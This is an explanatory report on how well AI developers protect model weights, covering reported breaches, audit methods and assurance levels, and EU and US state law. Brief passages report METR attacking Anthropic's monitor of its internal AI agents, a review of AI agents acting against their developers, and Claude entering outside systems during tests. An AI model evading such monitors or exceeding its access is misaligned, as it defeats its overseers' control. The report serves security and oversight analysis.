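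One of the ACLU's arguments is weaker. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for AI features, and the ACLU reads this as an implicit admission that those features leak data. The setting could equally be meant for people who don't want AI in their conversations, however secure it is.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has similar concerns. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem, though they are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. EFF also says that messaging companies must not let AI features lower the security of encrypted conversations, and must give users an accessible way to turn those features off. Meta accepts part of this in *Building Private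 Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), which makes optional use a design requirement.

The reply to these critics is that most people who consult an AI system now use an ordinary cloud service, which can read everything they type. Schneier points out that enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A curious employee can no longer simply open a log of conversations. Barczentewicz adds that people who don't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask at all, and cites the New York Times's litigation with OpenAI to show how intimate fragments of conversations could come out. A service that deletes each conversation after answering has little to hand over in a lawsuit.

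The two sides are partly comparing these services with different alternatives. Someone who opens Incognito Chat would probably have asked an ordinary chatbot otherwise, and is better off even if Meta could still break in with enough effort. WhatsApp's summaries are harder to defend, because without them the messages would normally stay on the participants' phones. The ACLU's preferred alternative, a smaller model on the phone, would keep them there, though with lower quality and drawbacks on older devices. Incognito Chat also mainly puts the user's own words at risk, whereas summarizing a group chat sends other people's messages to Meta's servers.

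## What breaches and leaks reveal about weight security

Incidents are some of the only evidence about AI developers' security that the developers don't select themselves. Meta chose its auditors and decided when to let them in, but a company has no say in when an intruder gets into its systems or when a reporter finds out. Developers still control much of what the public learns afterwards.

### Three events that headlines confuse

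An intruder who gets into a company's office systems, such as its internal chat and personnel records, may find many secrets but no weights.

Someone can also use a model without permission, by sending it prompts and reading the answers. The weights stay on the server, so the developer can end the misuse by blocking the connection.

Theft of weights is different because the thief copies the file itself.

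News coverage often blurs these differences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is about people who had reportedly used the model, not people who had copied or published it. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* is about an engineer whom prosecutors have charged only with intercepting conversations.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

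Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public learned of this in July 2024 from the New York Times, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that.

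In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach. They didn't announce it publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they didn't inform the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. These reasons may have been sincere, but anyone who took the lack of news in 2023 to mean that nobody had broken in was wrong for more than a year.

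### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of the now-disbanded US Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026, it told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral was using the agents in a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers to find vulnerabilities.

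*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post had seen. The agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which included business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights.

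Cathedral presents the intrusion as a warning that ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral's researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also accused them of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything they had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

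Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the US government, so an alarming result helps it market them, and Anthropic has an interest in reassuring its customers. The most neutral opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said many companies face the same difficult risk from outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

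Cathedral's evidence about whether it reached the weights is probably more useful than Anthropic's. The startup was trying to show how badly America's AI companies are defended, so it would have had good reason to announce that it had reached the weights, but press accounts of its draft mention no such claim. Anthropic doesn't trust Cathedral's account to be complete, so its denial has to rest on its own logs. Anthropic informed federal officials, but that doesn't mean they checked the logs.

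The intrusion doesn't contradict Anthropic's published security commitment, which concerns theft of weights, not salary records. It is also a weak test of that commitment, because the public accounts don't establish whether the agents tried to reach the weights from the office systems. The Slack messages may still matter because some of them discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网, and knowing how a model works helps a thief run or imitate it.

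The case also gives outsiders a rare look at Anthropic's monitoring. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." The quote doesn't specify how much of the activity the monitoring missed. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

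### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors allege that cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it.

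A former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

The device may have recorded executives' conversations, though the public doesn't know what, if anything, it captured. A microphone can't copy terabytes of weights. OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The statement reflects what OpenAI had found within two weeks of discovering the device, while the FBI was still investigating.

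Prosecutors and the defence dispute whether the case involves espionage. In October, prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and wrote that more serious charges might follow, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November, the defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating the investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

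A judge then allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody, KQED reports.

Unlike in the other cases, people outside the company can compel evidence here. The FBI can seize devices, and the defence can demand documents and challenge OpenAI's account in court. Constantin reports that the judge was already worried the defence wasn't getting all the evidence it should. But the charge concerns recorded conversations, so the trial may never examine whether anyone copied weights.

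### Unauthorised use of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give about 40 selected companies and institutions a preview of its Mythos model to improve their defences against hackers. A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day and had been using the model regularly since, according to Bloomberg's original report, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026).

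The Next Web reports that the group collects information about unreleased AI models and apparently guessed Mythos's web address. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the evidence of unauthorised use doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. It reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It had "no evidence" that its own systems were affected, according to Tech Brew (2026). Only Anthropic and its vendor could check that. Nothing in these reports suggests that the unauthorized users could copy the weights.

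The incident is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the weight file, but better evidence about how well it can restrict who uses a model. Unauthorized users had access for two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's statement doesn't establish whether the company had noticed before Bloomberg asked. As in the Cathedral case, they got in through another company, so Anthropic's security depended partly on that of its suppliers.

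### Has a developer confirmed a theft?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed the theft of unreleased weights in any of these four cases. In their press accounts of the Cathedral intrusion, Yildirim and 凤凰网 also list other recent security failures at AI companies, including a September break-in at OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, but neither mentions a confirmed theft of weights. If a frontier developer had confirmed one, it would have been major news, so its absence from these lists is a fairly good sign that none has, though it isn't conclusive.

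Weights have also leaked after developers gave them to outsiders. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. The public found out about both leaks because the files appeared on the internet, but a spy agency that wanted to run a stolen model secretly would have no reason to post it.

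### How much silence proves

The absence of a confirmed theft is more reassuring if a theft would probably have been detected and disclosed. The calculation below illustrates this with invented figures, which are not estimates for any company.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, a 40% chance that the developer would have detected such a theft, and a 50% chance that it would disclose a theft it had detected. Assume that the public has no other way to find out, and that nobody falsely reports a theft.

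Suppose 1,000 developers are in this position and thieves have stolen weights from 100 of them. Of those 100, 40 notice and 20 of them tell the public, which leaves 80 silent victims. The 900 developers that suffered no theft are also silent, so the chance that a silent developer is a victim is 80 out of 980, or about 8.2%. That is less than two percentage points below the 10% chance for all developers.

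In general, if $p$ is the initial chance of theft, $d$ the chance of detection and $s$ the chance of disclosure after detection, then:

$P(theft \mid silence) = \frac{p(1 - ds)}{1 - pds} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.082$

The next table keeps the initial chance at 10% and changes the other two figures, which are also invented.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure | Chance of theft after no report |
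|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 50% | 8.2% |
| Better detection | 90% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Compulsory disclosure, always obeyed | 40% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Both | 90% | 100% | 1.1% |
| A thief who is hard to detect | 10% | 50% | 9.5% |
| The same thief, with compulsory disclosure | 10% | 100% | 9.1% |

The absence of reported thefts is much stronger evidence that none occurred when companies have good detection and are also legally required to disclose what they find. Either one alone helps only a little, because a company can't report a theft it never noticed, and the public learns little from good monitoring if the company can keep the results to itself.

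The last two rows matter because the thieves who are hardest to detect are probably also the most capable, such as state intelligence agencies. Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover these attackers, and the absence of reported thefts is weakest as evidence that they haven't stolen weights.

The absence of a reported theft also does little to settle disagreements about whether one has occurred. With the original figures for detection and disclosure, someone who starts with a 50% estimate that a theft has occurred should still put the chance at about 44% after hearing of none.

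Real figures would be more useful than the invented ones, but the known incidents are a poor source for them because they exclude intrusions that nobody noticed. OpenAI reportedly found the recording device within about two days, and Anthropic noticed at least part of Cathedral's activity, so these cases could make detection look better than it is. The record on disclosure is less encouraging. Journalists broke three of the four stories, and the recording device became public through a criminal case after OpenAI had gone to the FBI. The assumption that the public hears only from the developer is therefore too pessimistic, since company insiders or intruders may also talk.

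Incidents also take time to become public. The press didn't report the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI until more than a year later. As of December 2026, the lack of reported thefts from autumn 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than the lack of reported thefts from 2024.

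## What auditors with inside access can establish

If a developer misses or doesn't disclose a theft of its weights, the public will probably not find out. An auditor with inside access can look for the weaknesses that would make a theft possible, before anyone exploits them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information, and includes weight theft among the risks that auditors should cover.

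### What an auditor can look at

Most of the useful evidence is internal records and computer settings:

- **Access records** show who opened or copied which files. The auditor can also check whether the people in the records could have altered them.
- **Network design** shows which machines can reach the weights and by what routes data can leave.
- **Key management** covers who can use the keys that decrypt the weights, and who can change the rules for releasing those keys.
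- **Staff permissions** show what each account can do, which may be more than its owner's job requires.
- **Physical sites** may differ from the documents that describe them.
- **Results of test intrusions** show how far hired attackers got and whether the company fixed what they found.

Outsiders see, at best, summaries of this material. An auditor could read the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 Risk Report and then check the controls directly.

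Even with inside access, an auditor who examines only a company's flagship product can report accurate facts and still give readers a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may guard its public service well while leaving its training machines or stored weights comparatively exposed. It may also have many versions of a model that such an audit would miss, including unfinished ones, versions adapted for particular customers and copies in a customer's data centre.

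### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can copy its weights.

The auditor first has to determine what the claim covers. "Employee" might or might not include contractors and the compute provider's technicians, and "the weights" might mean only the model on sale. The dispute over the word "insider" in Anthropic's policy shows how much can depend on such definitions.

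The auditor next reads the documents. The written policy might require a second person to approve every request for access. If it makes an exception that lets the head of infrastructure act alone in an emergency, the claim is false and the auditor can stop there.

If the policy holds up, the auditor compares it with the actual settings. The auditor mainly needs to find out who can change the approval rule, because an administrator who can switch it off alone can act without approval. Interviews help because staff often know about undocumented shortcuts.

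The auditor can then take a random sample of past requests and check that two different people really were involved in each. If a share $q$ of all requests broke the rule, the chance that a sample of $n$ requests contains at least one of them is roughly:

$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$

If 1% of logged requests break a rule, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a careless habit, but a poor way to catch a single theft. If only one request in 10,000 was improper, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. If someone copied the weights by a route that the company doesn't log, no sample of the log will reveal it.

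In the last step, a team with the company's permission starts with an ordinary employee's access and tries to obtain a dummy file that has the same protection as the weights, so the real weights never have to move. If most of the company's security staff don't know about the exercise, it also tests whether they notice the attempt.

Copying the weights would disprove the developer's claim, but failure would show only that this team didn't manage it in the time it had, from the starting point it was given. A careful auditor might conclude, "Between March and May, we found no way for one person in the roles we tested to copy the weights of the models now on sale." This conclusion is much narrower than the developer's claim, but much better supported than the developer's word alone.

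Anthropic has planned tests of this general kind. In October 2024, it said it would work with a range of outside specialists to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. It did not promise in that statement to publish the results.

In a related test that became public, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched some of them by August. The system isn't mainly a defence against theft, but the test shows that one person with inside access can find new vulnerabilities within weeks.

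### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Software companies usually answer customers' security questions by pointing to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Both involve an outside examiner, but the company has a lot of control over what the examiner looks at.

SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. An accounting firm writes it using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company being examined chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company also describes the system that the accountants will examine. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year. Companies normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

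ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification decides which parts of its business to include, assesses its own risks and chooses controls to deal with them. It has to justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. A certification body then checks that the company follows this process, and normally returns every year during the three years the certificate is valid.

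These examinations are useful because they can uncover careless mistakes that amateur and opportunistic attackers rely on, such as a former employee's account that still works. But unlike RAND's security levels, neither scheme specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop. A company could approve every request correctly, keep perfect records, pass both examinations and still lose its weights to an agency that knows of a flaw nobody else has found.

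An audit may not cover the weights. A company can get a SOC 2 report on the service its customers use without including the research machines where employees handle unreleased models. A customer concerned about theft should therefore read the scope description and ask whether it includes backups and the compute provider's machines.

In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described a risk-based approach "aligned with ISO 27001 standard". A company can align its practices with a standard without being certified, so customers can't conclude from that phrase alone that anyone outside the company has checked them.

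### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The levels would let readers see how strong a conclusion an audit can support. A high level wouldn't mean that a company is secure, because an auditor could conclude with high confidence that its defences are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence | Rough cost |
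|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, the company's written statements, a few internal documents | No glaring problems found, but the auditor relies heavily on what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of important systems, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | Can catch negligence and basic security failures, assuming that the company isn't lying | $1 million or more |
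| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Can catch most concealment, but not highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Can catch deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

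The paper acknowledges that the costs are loose estimates. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 audits would become feasible in the first half of the year, given some investment. It also projected that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

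AAL-1, the recommended minimum, would do little to verify the claim about employees and weights. An auditor at that level can compare the company's policies with its documents but, according to the paper, can't detect when people don't follow the documents. A two-person rule is most likely to fail in that way. Auditors check log samples and interview staff across the company only from AAL-2 up, so a reader who wants evidence about weight theft should probably regard AAL-2 as the minimum.

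Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on how to audit AI developers for safety and security. AVERI promotes these audits and proposes rules for them. The paper calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

The paper found that auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They mainly tested what models could do and paid less attention to how the company was run or to the controls around the model. Their assessments were one-off, and developers sometimes didn't name their evaluators.

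The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, and others work at organisations that would gain from more demand for audits. These interests are a reason to want someone else to judge which level each past review deserves, but not a reason to dismiss the scale, which mostly makes auditors' work look less conclusive than a customer might assume.

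### What outside reviewers have examined so far

Several METR reviews arranged by Anthropic show that a reviewer with inside access can disagree in public. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

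The sharpest disagreement was over the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then updated its review to account for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public report, and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

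These reviews cover dangers from the AI systems themselves, not the risk that someone steals them. The table of contents of Anthropic's February report lists an appendix on model weight security, but METR reviewed only the report's section on automated research. A reader who hears that "METR reviewed the Risk Report" could easily assume that METR also checked the security controls.

A full external review under Anthropic's current policy would cover security, but reviewers would only have to assess a written report. This Risk Report must describe the company's security measures and discuss how well they work, and each section must go to at least one reviewer. The reviewers comment on whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound. Anthropic doesn't require them to inspect a data centre, sample access records or try to steal model weights. Under the policy, reviewers should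 have experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't mention experience of breaking into networks.

The reviewers have some useful protections. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its choice of reviewer, and Anthropic asks the reviewer for a public commentary within 30 days. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy also provides for an outsider to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures. That check doesn't cover results, so Anthropic could pass it with weak defences if it had described them on time.

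A full review is required only in narrow circumstances. The Trust has been able to request one since April 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), it had not done so for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put an outside review first among the things that would settle the doubts that report raised.

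In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a single month. Anthropic also planned an independent METR review of incidents in which Claude got into outside computer systems during security tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both arrangements are close to security work, but they examine threats from the AI itself rather than from employees or foreign agencies.

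NCC Group's published review of Amazon's Nitro servers is relevant to weight security, but it can't establish how an AI developer handles copies of its weights kept elsewhere.

### Who pays, and how long the result lasts

The company being audited usually chooses the auditors and often pays them. An auditor who reports that a single employee can steal the weights may worry about not being hired again. Even an unpaid reviewer risks losing future access, because the company decides who gets it.

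For decades, some financial auditors have depended on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen as a result. Their remedies include disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they examine. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on payment models in which the money doesn't come directly from the audited company. Six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so many auditors may be hired before anyone has settled how to pay them.

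Some of the usual rules on auditor independence are hard to apply to AI. In other fields, regulators start to worry when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm could hardly avoid exceeding that share. Many of the relevant experts also hold shares in these companies, often because they used to work there.

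Companies can often fix problems before the auditor publishes, which is good for security and gives them a reason to cooperate. But if the public report lists only the problems that remain, readers won't learn, for example, that for the previous two years a single employee could have copied the weights. An auditor could avoid this by stating when each serious problem began and when it was fixed.

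Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Security arrangements as a whole change more slowly, so they suggest reviewing these once or twice a year, and again after major changes or incidents. For weights, a new data centre or compute provider should count as a major change. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

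When a report is redacted, an auditor can at least tell the public whether the missing parts matter. METR stated in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A similar statement about the redacted caveats in Anthropic's August report would give readers much more information than they have now.

Finally, a company can refuse to show the auditor something. Financial auditors have rules for this, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow them by drawing an unfavourable conclusion when the company has no good reason to refuse. But if audits are voluntary, the company can choose not to hire an auditor who insists on this.

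### The risk of letting auditors in

Every auditor with access is one more person whom a thief could bribe, impersonate or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to map this risk. The paper, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI with Google's support, drew on 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere.

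Their matrix compares kinds of access with kinds of harm and rates each combination as low, medium or high. The ratings are indicative and rest largely on expert judgement. These are the ones most relevant to weights:

| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Misuse of stolen logins | Access that continues after the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
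| Read the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reach the machines that run the model | Medium | High | High |

Every kind of access in the table carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts could use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues say that access to the machines is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

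Their study is about people who evaluate models, and security auditors need different access. An auditor checking whether an employee can copy the weights doesn't need to read them, and can use a dummy file for the live test. But the auditor needs to examine the machines, the network and the permissions, which carries the risks in the table's last row. The auditor's notes would also be worth stealing, because they would list the weaknesses in one place.

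Past incidents suggest these worries are reasonable. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after the company gave them to approved researchers. According to rud.is's account of the August report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an access key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, but not copy the weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. None of these people were auditors, but an auditor's login could be compromised in the same way.

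Hurel and colleagues recommend fairly ordinary precautions: giving outsiders only the access they need, recording their sessions, making their logins expire automatically and checking the evaluator's own security before the work starts. For the most sensitive material, an auditor can work on the developer's premises, on machines that block exports. These measures also let the developer watch the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests.

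TEEs might let an auditor test a model without the developer handing it over or the auditor revealing the test questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting organised by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes a method for doing this from OpenMined, which develops privacy software. OpenMined has tested its software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. According to the workshop account, current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

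If the machines stayed in the developer's building, the weights would be fairly safe from an auditor who connected remotely and so couldn't attach a device to the server's memory. The auditor's secret questions would be less safe from the developer, whose staff could attach one. This matters for tests of a model's behaviour, because a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass. It matters much less for an audit of weight security, because the auditor has to examine what people and machines at the company can do, and an enclave can't replace that work.

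## What laws and government agreements require

Developers have a harder time refusing a regulator's demands than an auditor's. Three laws now deal with the security of model weights. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Both state laws put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

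The US government also has a voluntary agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of the four requires a company to make users' prompts unreadable to its own staff.

The California column below follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026. The accord column relies on two press reports, Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

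| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force. Fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Weight security | "Adequate" protection. The code lists measures | Describe the company's practices, then follow them | The same, but "in detail" | Not mentioned in the reported terms |
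| What the company must publish | Under the code, a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | Nothing |
| What it may withhold | Details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Everything |
| Who can inspect | The European Commission can demand information and test the model | The law creates no inspection power | A new state office can write further reporting rules | An auditor that the company hires |
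| Penalty for a false statement | For misleading the Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |

### What Europe counts as adequate

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An introductory explanatory passage mentions model theft and suggests securing the weights, but it doesn't specify how much security is enough.

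The Code of Practice is much more specific. A company that signs it has to state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then has to adopt the listed measures or others that achieve the same aims. For unpublished weights, the measures include a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption in storage and in transit, and tight limits on access. They also include confidential computing with attested TEEs, where appropriate.

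The company gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework but publishes at most a summary, from which it may remove sensitive parts.

Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025. They still have to comply with the Act, but they can show in another way that their protection is adequate.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request any information it needs to judge compliance, appoint outside experts, and demand access to a model, including its source code. These are the strongest inspection powers of the four. Testing a model mainly shows what it can do, but a request for information could presumably cover access records or the results of test intrusions, which are better evidence about theft.

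### California and New York: describe it, then do it

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York copied this wording, but its law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on 24 October 2026, still lists 1 January 2027 as the section's effective date.

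Neither state sets a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with the duty to describe its defences even if they are weak. The descriptions are binding, however, because both laws also make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework.

A promise that two people must approve every request for the weights becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. A promise to take "appropriate measures" also becomes enforceable, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company broke it. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to prefer vague promises, although New York's "in detail" requirement should limit how vague they can be.

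The word "internal" means the framework has to address insiders. A developer could apparently comply by stating that it doesn't try to stop engineers who have access to the weights. Readers would at least learn this from the framework itself rather than from an argument over a footnote.

"Unreleased" is less clear because neither law defines it. It most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include those of Claude and ChatGPT. It could also mean the weights of models that aren't yet on sale. On that reading, the duty would end when the model went on sale, which is often when copies of the weights go to more data centres.

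An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act went further, according to Mondaq. It required an annual independent audit with a published summary and let state officials see the developer's safety and security protocol without redactions. The final law has neither provision. Governor Kathy Hochul had insisted on changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

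Some New York legislators want to restore part of what the state gave up. One State Senate bill would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks and whether their redactions were lawful. Another bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would have the regulator set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

### When a developer has to report a theft

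Both state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency copies a model's weights in March and uses the model for research, and the developer discovers the theft in April. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft by itself doesn't trigger a report in either state. If the stolen model helps someone carry out a deadly attack in November, the duty to report arises then, but only if the developer learns that its model was involved.

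Lawmakers chose this limit over a broader rule in an early New York State Senate version of the bill. That version counted theft, unauthorised access or "escape" of the weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been injured.

The EU's code is closer to that earlier version. A company that has signed it should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. The developer in the example could therefore have to report to the EU in April without having to report to California, even if its headquarters are there.

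The public might not learn of a reported incident, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's reports, must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. New York's summaries start a year later. There are so few frontier developers that a summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

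Securities law comes closer to requiring public disclosure. A company listed in the United States generally has to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company itself makes the first judgement about what is material. Stolen weights would probably be material to a company whose main asset is its models, but Google could more easily argue that its business is large enough to absorb the loss. The Justice Department can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

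### Who gets to read the redacted parts

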